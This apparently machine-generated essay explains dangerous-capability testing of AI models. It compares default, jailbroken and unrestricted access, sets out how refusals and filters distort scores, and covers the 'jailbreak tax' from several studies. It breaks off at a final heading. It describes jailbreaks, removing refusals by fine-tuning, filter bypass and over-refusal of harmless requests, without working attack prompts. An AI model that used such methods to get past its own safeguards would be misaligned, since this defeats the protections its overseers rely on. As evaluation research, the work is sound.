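# Testing AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities: Default Access, Jailbroken Access and Domain Experts

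## Capability tests and the kinds of access a tester can have

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and private evaluators run their own. The tests include sets of exam questions, simulated attacks on software, and experiments in which people attempt a laboratory task with a model's help. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

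The results are harder to interpret than they look, as an invented example shows. A chemist is making indigo, the dye in blue jeans, but her last step yields brown tar instead of blue powder. She describes her procedure to a public chatbot and asks what went wrong. The chatbot refuses to answer because her question resembles a request for help with a dangerous synthesis. A friend at the company that built the chatbot then enters the same question into an internal version that never refuses. That version identifies a likely mistake, and when the chemist corrects it, she gets blue powder.

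If the exchange were one item in a test, a tester with the public chatbot would record a failure and a tester with the internal version would record a success. Both would be right, because the public chatbot shows the model's compliance (what it will do when asked), while the internal version shows its capability (what it can do). Testers usually report compliance as a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

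Neither record shows how much the chemist gained. Without the model, she might have found the mistake in a textbook within ten minutes, while a student might have searched for a week. A student given the right answer might still have ruined the next batch. This gain is called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the AI company Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of two models, describes uplift as help towards serious harm that a person could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. Uplift depends on the person and the alternatives as much as on the model, so testers cannot measure it from the model's answers alone.

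The literature sometimes conflates capability with uplift. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a harmful capability as a model's "capacity to enhance a user's ability to cause harm", which is close to uplift, but suggests measuring it with benchmark scores, which measure capability. The paper separates capability from refusal much more strictly, and a small comparison in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows the benefit of doing so.

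The study compared four models that are now long out of date. The researchers had no versions without safeguards, so they measured capability with chemistry questions too mild to trigger a refusal. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1, both from OpenAI, answered 70 to 75% of the mild questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the mild questions correctly. This made o1 similar to GPT-4o in capability but to Gemini in compliance, which neither measure would show alone.

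The difference affects what a company may do next. Under the scheme Bowen and colleagues propose, a model that lacks a dangerous capability but readily complies with dangerous requests may still be fit for release, though its safeguards need work before a stronger successor arrives. A model that has the capability but reliably refuses such requests may be fit for release through an interface the company controls. Its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, are not fit for release, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away.

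### What safeguards do to a request

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. They come in layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes a full set.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. A refusal is therefore text that the model generates, like any other answer. OpenAI also trains its models to give what it calls safe completions, answers that stay within the safety policy and may leave part of a question unanswered. These are hard for a tester to interpret, because general advice without the useful detail looks the same whether the model is withholding the detail or lacks it.

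Filters are separate programs that scan what goes into the model and what comes out. On Astra, a fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model identifies the kind of risk in the response and blocks the response if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor patterns of activity inside Astra as it writes, and can hold back the text while another check runs. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of biological requests separately from the filters, so they are less likely to both fail on the same request.

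When the filters on Claude Fable 5 flagged a question, Anthropic passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it, and told the user. At launch this happened to most questions about biology and chemistry. The indigo chemist might well have received an answer from Opus 4.8, and a tester who overlooked the notice would have graded the wrong model. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity tests because Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests.

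Filters block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology filter because the alternative was to delay the model's release while it refined a narrower one. A block on a public product is therefore weak evidence that the question was dangerous, and no evidence of whether the model could have answered it correctly.

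Account monitoring works more slowly, tracking a user's behaviour over many requests. At OpenAI, an account that passes a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then watch the account more closely, restrict it, ban it, or have Astra refuse a wider range of its requests. Anthropic stores all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

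This last layer, account monitoring, can spoil a test without anyone noticing. A tester who sends several hundred questions about weapons from an ordinary account looks like someone the monitoring is meant to catch. If the company tightens restrictions on the account halfway through, the final score averages results from two different systems, with the later questions tested under stricter safeguards than the earlier ones.

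### The ladder of access

A developer can let a tester bypass some or all of a model's safeguards. Access can be divided into five levels, from least to most: the public product, the same interface with the filters off, a helpful-only model, permission to fine-tune, and the full weights.

Default access, which means using the public product as an ordinary customer would, is the right choice for testing how a system behaves in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, treats the ability to query a system and read its outputs as the minimum for any audit because the outputs show this behavior. Default access is a poor choice for measuring capability. Safeguards can hide the full extent of what a model can do, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*,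 and limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few answers for sound statistics. The tester also cannot study the filters separately from the model, a limit that Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

Companies have lately added an intermediate level of access for vetted customers. OpenAI's is called Daybreak Blue and serves security professionals who defend networks. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that require a working demonstration that a software flaw is exploitable. Astra completed 2.4% of them with default access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue still leaves much restricted, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate, broader set of cyber requests with it. Anyone who quotes a score for Astra therefore has to say which configuration was tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that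 the results in its charts reflect Daybreak Blue and "not the default production configuration". Anthropic gives the two configurations different names, Fable for the general public and Mythos for vetted organisations. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that they are the same underlying model.

With the filters off, a tester faces only the model's trained refusals. Comparing the results with those from the public product shows how much each layer blocks. Developers run many of their own tests this way. OpenAI reports, for example, that Astra without its production filters refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts. In a variant of this access, the filters stay on and the tester can see how they respond. For example, four private firms that tried to break Astra's safeguards used a testing interface that gave them feedback on blocking decisions at different stages.

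A helpful-only model follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. A tester can ask it hazardous questions directly, and a bad answer is much better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Developers often have to build such a version specially. Bowen and colleagues explain that a company may train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so there is no earlier version without refusal training.

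The names for these versions don't reliably indicate how often a model refuses. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without reporting how often they refused, and that some models Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has no safeguards, but in another that it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters but keeps its refusal training, and Anthropic uses a separate helpful-only variant for some of its tests. Outside evaluators may receive a version with refusal training, one without it, or both.

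A tester with permission to fine-tune can train the model further on a smaller set of examples. This can remove any remaining refusals. It can also bring out abilities that prompting has not, because a model may have learned the relevant knowledge in training but still use it badly on an unfamiliar kind of task. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect fine-tuning to give a more reliable upper estimate of capability. Fine-tuning also imitates what some real attackers can do. Bowen and colleagues noted that, at the time of their review, Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restriction on the training data.

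At the highest level of access, the tester holds the full weights and can watch and alter the model's internal activity while it runs. This makes automated attacks far more efficient, because the tester can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the output. It also permits interpretability work, the study of what a model's internal states represent. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning the model had missed entirely. Sharing the weights is a security risk, because a company cannot take back a leaked copy. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which the tester can run any procedure on the model through the company's interface but cannot copy the weights. Every user of an open-weight model already has the highest level of access, because anyone can download the weights.

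Researchers often classify access by how much of the model a tester can see. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access opens everything. Charnock and colleagues use these terms to build three formal access levels, which they match to a European code of practice. These levels don't separate models that refuse requests from models that don't. A helpful-only model counts as black-box access, since the tester still only sends text and reads text. A report that mentions only "black-box testing" therefore leaves out whether the refusals were on, which is the most important detail for a capability test. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

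### What the tester brings

Access limits what a tester can find, but the results also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or further training. Nobody knows when elicitation is complete. OpenAI tried a variety of elicitation methods on Astra but calls its results a lower bound, because longer runs or better tools might reveal more capability.

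Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent or in the public interest, to find out how it fails. Red teams often look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a safeguarded model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that capability evaluations show whether a model needs safeguards, while red teaming shows whether its existing safeguards are enough.

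They also call it naive to assume that outsiders cannot misuse a model if the company's own testers cannot, mainly because a real attacker may put in far more effort. To compensate, they propose giving the red team advantages that an attacker would lack, such as filters set to a looser threshold or full knowledge of the safeguards.

The tester's knowledge matters as well as their effort. A domain expert is a tester with professional knowledge of the hazardous field, such as virology, chemistry or network intrusion. In the indigo case, someone with no knowledge of chemistry could not have described the failed step precisely enough to get a useful reply, or told a correct diagnosis from a fluent but wrong one.

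The claim examined here is that a test by non-experts with default access cannot show that a model is safe. Such a test may find nothing dangerous because the safeguards blocked requests that a more determined person could get through, or because the testers did not know what to ask or could not recognise a dangerous answer. The claim applies only to tests that find nothing, since a harmful answer from an ordinary account is evidence against the safeguards no matter who obtained it.

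## How refusals and filters change a test score

A tester with default access usually counts a refusal as a failure, since the model did not do what the tester asked. The score then combines how often the model answers with how often its answers are right:

observed success = compliance rate × accuracy when the model answers

A model that refuses most questions can get the same score as a much weaker model that answers them all, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which model produced it. Suppose a tester puts 1,000 hazardous questions to a public chatbot. It refuses 880 and answers 120, a compliance rate of 12%. Of the 120 answers, 84 are correct, an accuracy of 70%, so the chatbot scores 84 out of 1,000, or 8.4%. A much weaker model that never refuses answers all 1,000 questions, gets 84 right, and also scores 8.4%. Removing the first model's refusals could raise its score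 to 70%. The second model has no refusals to remove, so 8.4% is already its limit.

The formula also shows why default-access scores can miss gains in capability. If a successor to the first model answers with 90% accuracy and still complies with 12% of requests, its score rises only to 10.8%. If the developer also improves the refusal training and compliance falls to 9%, the score drops to 8.1%, and the more capable model looks slightly less dangerous than the one it replaced.

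A tester who knows the compliance rate can recover the 70% accuracy by dividing 8.4% by 12%. This is valid only if the questions the model answered were about as hard as the ones it refused. If it answered the mild questions and refused the serious ones, its accuracy on the serious ones remains unknown. There may also be too few answers for a reliable estimate, since 12% of a 50-question test is six answers. A jailbreak that raises compliance may also lower accuracy.

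### One model, with and without its refusals

The cleanest way to separate the two factors is to test the same model twice, once with its refusals and once without. Researchers outside the AI companies have mostly done this with open-weight models, because they can modify those themselves.

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test, a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model was Meta's Llama-2-70B, then the largest with public weights and now long obsolete. Seventeen participants, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours to find out how someone could obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because most people today have some immunity to its descendants, which makes a new pandemic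 unlikely. Each participant used Meta's ordinary chat version of the model side by side with a version that other developers had trained not to refuse.

The researchers told participants to make their pretended malice obvious. They wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and expected even Llama-2's imperfect refusal training to make it refuse a self-declared bioterrorist. The version with refusal training nearly always refused, while the version without it nearly always tried to help. The researchers then checked the chat logs against a private list of the information a person would need. Nobody had obtained all of it, though one participant came very close. All but one of the participants said the version without refusals was much more helpful.

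This is good evidence about compliance but poor evidence about uplift, because the hackathon had no comparison group that used only the internet. Every participant could search the web and used both versions of the model, taking answers from either one to frame the next question. Nobody can therefore say how much of a participant's progress came from the version without refusals. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was available elsewhere, and replied that models make such information faster to find and easier to understand, which affects what people attempt. That may well be right, but it is a claim about uplift, and they would have needed an internet-only group to test it.

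The chat logs also complicate the formula. After one refusal, the ordinary version often refused later questions that were not openly malicious, so its compliance rate depended on the order of the questions. Accuracy also depended on the person asking. Whenever participants had missed a piece of information, the researchers themselves asked the version without refusals for it, and it could always supply the answer.

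In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured both factors for a whole family of models. The toolkit is software from the research organisation FAR.AI for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards. It estimates a model's capacity to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests, which the researchers call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference in that capacity between the released model and the same model without safeguards.

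The researchers measured accuracy and compliance on separate sets of questions and multiplied the results. They would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts, but they knew of no such set, and publishing one would itself be a hazard. They measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are close to hazardous knowledge but mostly harmless in themselves. The toolkit takes whichever of the four options the model rates most probable, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. They measured compliance in biology with 283 openly harmful questions, and an automated grader judged whether each response complied.

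The study tested five Llama-3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy in biology rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But compliance with harmful requests rose from under 5% for most of the released models to as much as 95% for the altered versions. One 70-billion-parameter model was an exception, with much higher compliance even before it was altered.

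If the score is compliance multiplied by accuracy, then at 5% compliance, accuracies of 55% and 85% give scores of about 3% and 4%, a difference a tester could easily attribute to noise. At 95% compliance, the scores are 52% and 81%. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in their measurements. The score stayed roughly constant as model size increased in the released models, but rose with size once the safeguards were removed. They concluded that tests with the safeguards on are misleading about what a malicious user could do with an open-weight model.

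The direction of that result is more reliable than the percentages. A model that knew nothing but always complied would still have a product of about 25%, because it would get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes. Removing safeguards can also damage a model in ways that a multiple-choice test misses. After one of the two removal methods, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions were typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points lower, although their multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

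In one small experiment, removing refusals did not multiply scores as expected. In an appendix to their paper on reporting results with and without safeguards, Bowen and colleagues trained five Llama-3 models not to refuse and gave them 39 dangerous chemistry questions to answer in their own words. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 80% to 8%, so it answered more than four times as many questions, but its share of correct answers fell from 18% to 15%. Only one of the five models improved. The figures for the 3-billion-parameter model cannot both be right, because it was recorded as refusing 84% of the questions and answering 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. Bowen and colleagues note that their automated grader is imperfect, and they trust the multiple-choice results more. The experiment shows that the training removed most of the refusals, but it is weak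 evidence of how much the models knew.

### Substitutes for a version without refusals

Outsiders usually cannot test a closed model both with and without its safeguards, because companies keep the versions without safeguards private. Bowen and colleagues therefore relied on the roughly 400 chemistry questions in WMDP, which are mild, to compare o1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They treated each model's accuracy as a lower bound on what it could do without safeguards.

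The researchers kept only the 39 rewritten, dangerous versions of these questions that a separate safety classifier labelled unsafe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered 55% of the mild questions correctly, but it complied with only 10 to 15% of the dangerous ones, as did o1 and Gemini. That is four to six answers per model, too few to rank the three against each other. GPT-4o complied with 50%, or about 20 questions, and that difference is hard to attribute to chance.

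Multiplying Bowen and colleagues' two measurements, which they did not do themselves, reproduces the problem in the worked example. The product is about 36% for GPT-4o, 7 to 11% for o1, 6 to 8% for Claude and 5 to 7% for Gemini. By this figure alone, o1 looks similar to Claude and Gemini, although its chemistry knowledge was about the same as GPT-4o's.

How a company should respond to these scores depends on how much capability it will accept. Bowen and colleagues reason that if 60% accuracy on the mild questions is too much, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release. By the same standard, o1 might be safe behind an interface that OpenAI controls, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even with public weights. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four could be released, and GPT-4o's high compliance would be a warning about its successors. They offer these conclusions only as illustrations,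 which is sensible because nobody has established what WMDP score corresponds to a real danger.

The multiple-choice format is a good substitute for a version of the model without refusals, partly because the format itself suppresses refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that when the answer options were removed, models refused many WMDP questions they had answered correctly with the options present. The researchers also examined the internal activity of one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it settled on a letter quickly, without the build-up that precedes a refusal in ordinary conversation. A high WMDP score from a public chatbot is therefore evidence that the model has the knowledge, but not that its safeguards would fail on a real request.

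### Filters on current models

On the closed models of late 2026, few refusals come from the models' training. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested seven closed-weight and three open-weight models with default access and recorded 5,614 refusals on the closed models. The companies' filters caused 99.5% of these by stopping the request or passing it to another model, and the models themselves declined the other 28.

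The benchmark has 430 tasks, each built on a known software flaw. A model has to explain the flaw, then write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), then write an exploit (a working attack). Each model had one attempt at each of these three parts, or 1,290 attempts in all. Three security experts rated how far each proof of concept would take an attacker towards a working attack. The study counts all the exploits and the high-rated proofs of concept as risky, and everything else as safe. A refusal counts as a failure.

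On the risky parts, five of the seven closed models scored zero, including GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 21.6% and 41.4%. The three open-weight models, which rarely refused, scored between 59% and 64%. These scores are a useful measure of what an ordinary customer can get, but they would make no sense as a ranking of hacking ability, and Saebo and colleagues do not present them as one.

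Two models can both score zero with default access and still differ greatly in capability. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero on the risky tasks in CyberDualEval with default access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, asking them to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

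AISI used different tasks from Saebo and colleagues, so this is not a paired comparison. For a current closed model, the closest thing to a paired comparison is OpenAI's two scores for Astra on exploit tasks, 2.4% with default access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. If Astra is equally accurate with either kind of access when it answers, the formula implies that it complied with fewer than 3% of the tasks under default access. Nearly all of the difference between the scores would then come from safeguards.

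Anthropic's models come close to the earlier example of a new model that looks less dangerous than its predecessor. On the safe tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 78.1% of the time when it complied, compared with 60.3% for the older Opus 4.8. On the risky tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 21.6% and Opus 5.5 scored zero. Anyone who tracked only the risky-task score would have concluded that the danger had disappeared, even though the underlying skill had increased.

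### What counts as a refusal

The formula treats each request as either answered or refused, but real responses often fall somewhere in between. A model that works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, can do a lot of work before a filter stops it. In CyberDualEval, GPT-6 Astra's refusals were almost all immediate, while Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average before a refusal. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace before the refusal. Those cases count as refusals, although a real attacker would have had the code.

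Text answers are similarly hard to classify, because a model can reply at length without giving what was requested. *BioTIER* (2026), which measured how 52 models respond to 542 biology prompts by default, counts a reply as compliance if it contains the specific information requested, whatever warnings surround it. A reply that offers only general or related information counts as a refusal. This rule is practical, but it makes the compliance measure depend partly on capability, because a model that tries to help and knows only generalities is counted as having refused.

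The wording of a request also affects how often a model refuses. On a subset of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues tried four ways of adding context about who was asking and why. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without the added context and between 20.8% and 50.6% with it. Opus 5.5 still refused 100% of risky requests when context was added, and it refused more of the safe ones. A compliance rate therefore applies to a model and a particular set of prompts, so two testers can honestly report different rates for the same model.

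A compliance rate that covers only harmful requests is a poor measure of safeguard quality, even if it is accurate. *RefusalBench* (2026) ranked models on biology prompts by overall refusal rate and then by Youden's J, which is higher when a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. A model that refuses every request, or none, gets a J of zero. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but a J close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J. In CyberDualEval, the five models that refused every risky request also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

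### What a positive and a negative result support

The table below shows what a tester can conclude from each kind of result. A positive result means the model gave dangerous help or completed a dangerous task, and a negative result means it did neither.

| | Default access | Unrestricted access |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive result** | The model has the capability, and the safeguards failed on these requests. An ordinary customer could get the same help. How often they fail remains open. | The model has the capability. Whether the product's safeguards would have stopped the request remains open. |
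| **Negative result** | These testers got no dangerous help with these requests. The model may lack the capability, or the safeguards may have hidden it. | The model probably lacks the capability, if the testers worked hard at elicitation and removing the safeguards did not damage the model. The product probably lacks it too. |

Default and unrestricted access differ most in what a negative result means. With default access, a negative result has at least two explanations: the model may lack the knowledge, or refusals and filters may have hidden it. Asking more questions of the same kind will not settle which is right. Unrestricted access rules out the second explanation. Testers may still have failed to draw out everything the model can do, but they can reduce that problem with more work. Given the trivia scores in the Llama-3 study, they should also check that the altered model is as good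 as the original on harmless tasks. Otherwise they may mistake damage from the alteration for a lack of dangerous knowledge.

Positive results are easier to interpret than negative ones, although they don't measure uplift. If a model shows a dangerous capability through an ordinary account, testers don't need an unrestricted test to confirm it. A positive result from an unrestricted test doesn't show whether the safeguards work, because they were off.

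### Whether unrestricted tests overstate the risk

The usual objection to unrestricted testing is that it measures something customers cannot use. When a company or government institute reports that a model broke into a well-defended network, readers may assume that the product on sale could do the same. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) warns that its results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", but news headlines can omit such warnings. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs and notes that the safeguards were off, but its headline does not mention the safeguards.

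The objection is correct about the product, because an unrestricted score does not estimate how often customers will get dangerous help, and nobody should quote it as if it did. But that doesn't mean testers should leave the safeguards on. In another AISI exercise, seven models attempted two simulated networks. AISI says it wanted to measure what the models can "genuinely do" under conditions like those of a capable human attacker, so it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

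In releasing Astra, OpenAI treated what the model can do and whether its protections are good enough as separate questions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The same document announces the model's broad release, with stronger protections against harmful use. The rating and the release are consistent only if those protections work. The rating shows how much depends on them, but only tests of the protected product can show whether they are good enough.

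Bowen and colleagues argue for publishing test results both with and without safeguards. The result without safeguards estimates the harm if an attacker gets past them, whether by a jailbreak, through a fine-tuning service, or by stealing the weights. The result with safeguards estimates what an attacker could do with the product as released. They treat this second estimate as a lower bound, because nobody can try every attack in advance. Comparing the two results also shows how much the company is relying on its safeguards.

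A company can argue that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks a dangerous capability or that it reliably refuses to use it. Some critics think that once one of these arguments succeeds, the other is redundant. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second result still helps a company plan for stronger successors and for the failure of its safeguards. This is a strong reason to run both tests but a weaker reason to make every release wait for both, since a model that plainly lacks the capability does little harm by complying with harmful requests.

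Running both tests also carries risks. If a company builds a version without refusals only for testing, someone could steal it. Publishing detailed results might help attackers choose a model. Bowen and colleagues would restrict access to the unprotected version. They would let companies say publicly only whether a model had crossed a set threshold, and give the full methods and results to a government institute in confidence.

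They surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that few came close to this standard. OpenAI reported results for both versions of o1. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with the safeguards on, and Anthropic had published results only for its "low-refusal" versions. Meta had published a single sentence about its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, without specifying which version of the model it had tested.

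Some test reports still leave out whether the model's safeguards were on. The security firm Irregular tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation on 226 challenges involving real software and devices. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The "Testing Configuration" section of Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the three sets of tasks but does not include this information. The firm concludes that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Readers cannot tell whether this conclusion applies to the product anyone can buy or to a version that only testers have.

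## What a test with a jailbroken model measures

An outside tester who wants to measure capability but has no helpful-only model can try a jailbreak instead. If the jailbreak works, the model answers most of the questions it would otherwise have refused, and the compliance rate in the formula above rises.

The other factor, accuracy, may fall at the same time. The model has to process the jailbreak along with the question, so it may make mistakes it would not otherwise make. If the indigo chemist had jailbroken the public chatbot, she might have got a confident but wrong diagnosis and made another batch of brown tar. She would have concluded that the chatbot could not diagnose the problem, although her friend's internal version could.

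Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ baseline accuracy

The baseline is the same model's accuracy when nothing makes it refuse. Accuracy under the jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answers, so remaining refusals lower the compliance rate but don't change the tax. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%, because the model has lost a quarter of its baseline accuracy.

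The score from a jailbroken test therefore has three factors:

observed success = compliance rate × baseline accuracy × (1 − jailbreak tax)

The chatbot in the earlier example complied with 12% of 1,000 hazardous questions and was right 70% of the time when it answered. If a jailbreak raises its compliance to 90% at a tax of 30%, it answers 900 questions and gets 49% of them right, for a score of 44.1%. That is far above the 8.4% it scored with default access, but well below the 70% it could reach without refusals. A tester who has only the jailbroken score cannot tell how far it understates what the chatbot can do.

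### Making harmless questions forbidden

The jailbreak tax is hard to measure on dangerous requests. Judging whether weapon instructions are correct takes rare expertise, and even an expert could not tell whether the same model would have done better without the jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by taking harmless questions with known answers and making models refuse them.

They did this in three ways. They instructed some models to refuse all questions on a topic, such as mathematics or biology. They fine-tuned others on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusal training and reworded arithmetic problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking. The rewording alone might have confused Claude, so they used its accuracy on versions about unicorns and magic potions as the baseline.

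The researchers tried eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks and found that accuracy fell by up to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under the most damaging jailbreak, it solved only about 8% of the problems it answered, a relative loss of 91%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced its accuracy. When the researchers overrode their own instruction to refuse with a contrary one, the model's accuracy returned to normal, so the losses came from the jailbreaks rather than the instruction.

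A jailbroken model can give a wrong answer that looks correct. In one problem, a worker receives several pay rises, and the model has to compare his earnings with a colleague's. The correct difference is 20 kilograms of cargo, which the model found when the cargo was harmless. After the researchers changed the cargo to contraband and jailbroke the model, it gave a detailed explanation but misapplied some of the pay rises and arrived at 7 kilograms. A tester who could not do the arithmetic would have had no reason to doubt that answer.

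The rate at which a jailbreak got answers also didn't show whether it made them less accurate. One jailbreak that preserved accuracy well got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biosecurity questions. On Claude, two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaking cut accuracy by as much as 26%. A tester who chooses a jailbreak for its compliance rate may therefore choose one that makes the answers much less accurate.

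Jailbreaks removed about the same share of accuracy from Llama models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, although Nikolić and colleagues had expected that larger models might lose less. The loss did not consistently increase with harder mathematics. The most damaging jailbreak removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, and an even larger share on the school problems.

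### Smaller losses on stronger models

A later study of newer models found that capability does make a difference. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested five of the company's Claude models with 28 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced outsiders who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards for a bounty or as professional red-teamers.

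The researchers used five benchmarks of harmless multiple-choice questions related to biology. For every combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They measured the baseline the same way, without a jailbreak. No single way of asking was best in more than about 20% of the combinations, so a tester who tries only one is likely to underestimate what a jailbroken model can do.

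The table shows the share of baseline accuracy that each model lost, averaged over the jailbreaks and calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues published. "Maximum thinking" is a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers.

| Model | Mean of all five benchmarks | WMDP biology (mostly recall) | GPQA Diamond (mostly reasoning) | DNA cloning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
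| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 33% | 39% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24% | 14% | 27% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| Opus 4.5 | 12% | 7% | 18% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11% | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 2% | 6% | 25% |

Zhu and colleagues scored every question and counted refusals and unreadable replies as wrong answers, so these losses are not quite the tax as Nikolić and colleagues defined it. If anything, counting those replies makes the losses look larger than they were on the questions the models answered.

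Zhu and colleagues think the weaker models often failed because they could not work out what the question was, not because the science was too hard. Models tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text to the request, and stronger models coped better with this extra work. That would also help to explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from size. Their largest Llama model scored only slightly higher than the middle one on the biosecurity questions, at 83% against 79%, so their study compared a narrower range of ability. The two studies also used different jailbreaks. The later study is the better guide to a current model, although it covers only one company's models and even Opus 4.6 is now several releases old.

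Most of the 7.7% average loss comes from the cloning problems, where Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking fell from 97% to 73%, a relative loss of 25%. Its average loss on the other four benchmarks was only about 3.5%. The cloning scores are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the benchmark has 33 questions, so the 25% figure is rough.

Even so, the cloning problems show that a jailbroken test can understate progress. Without a jailbreak, accuracy on them rose by 21 percentage points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, compared with about 10 points under the jailbreaks.

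### Reasoning, long tasks and the strongest attack

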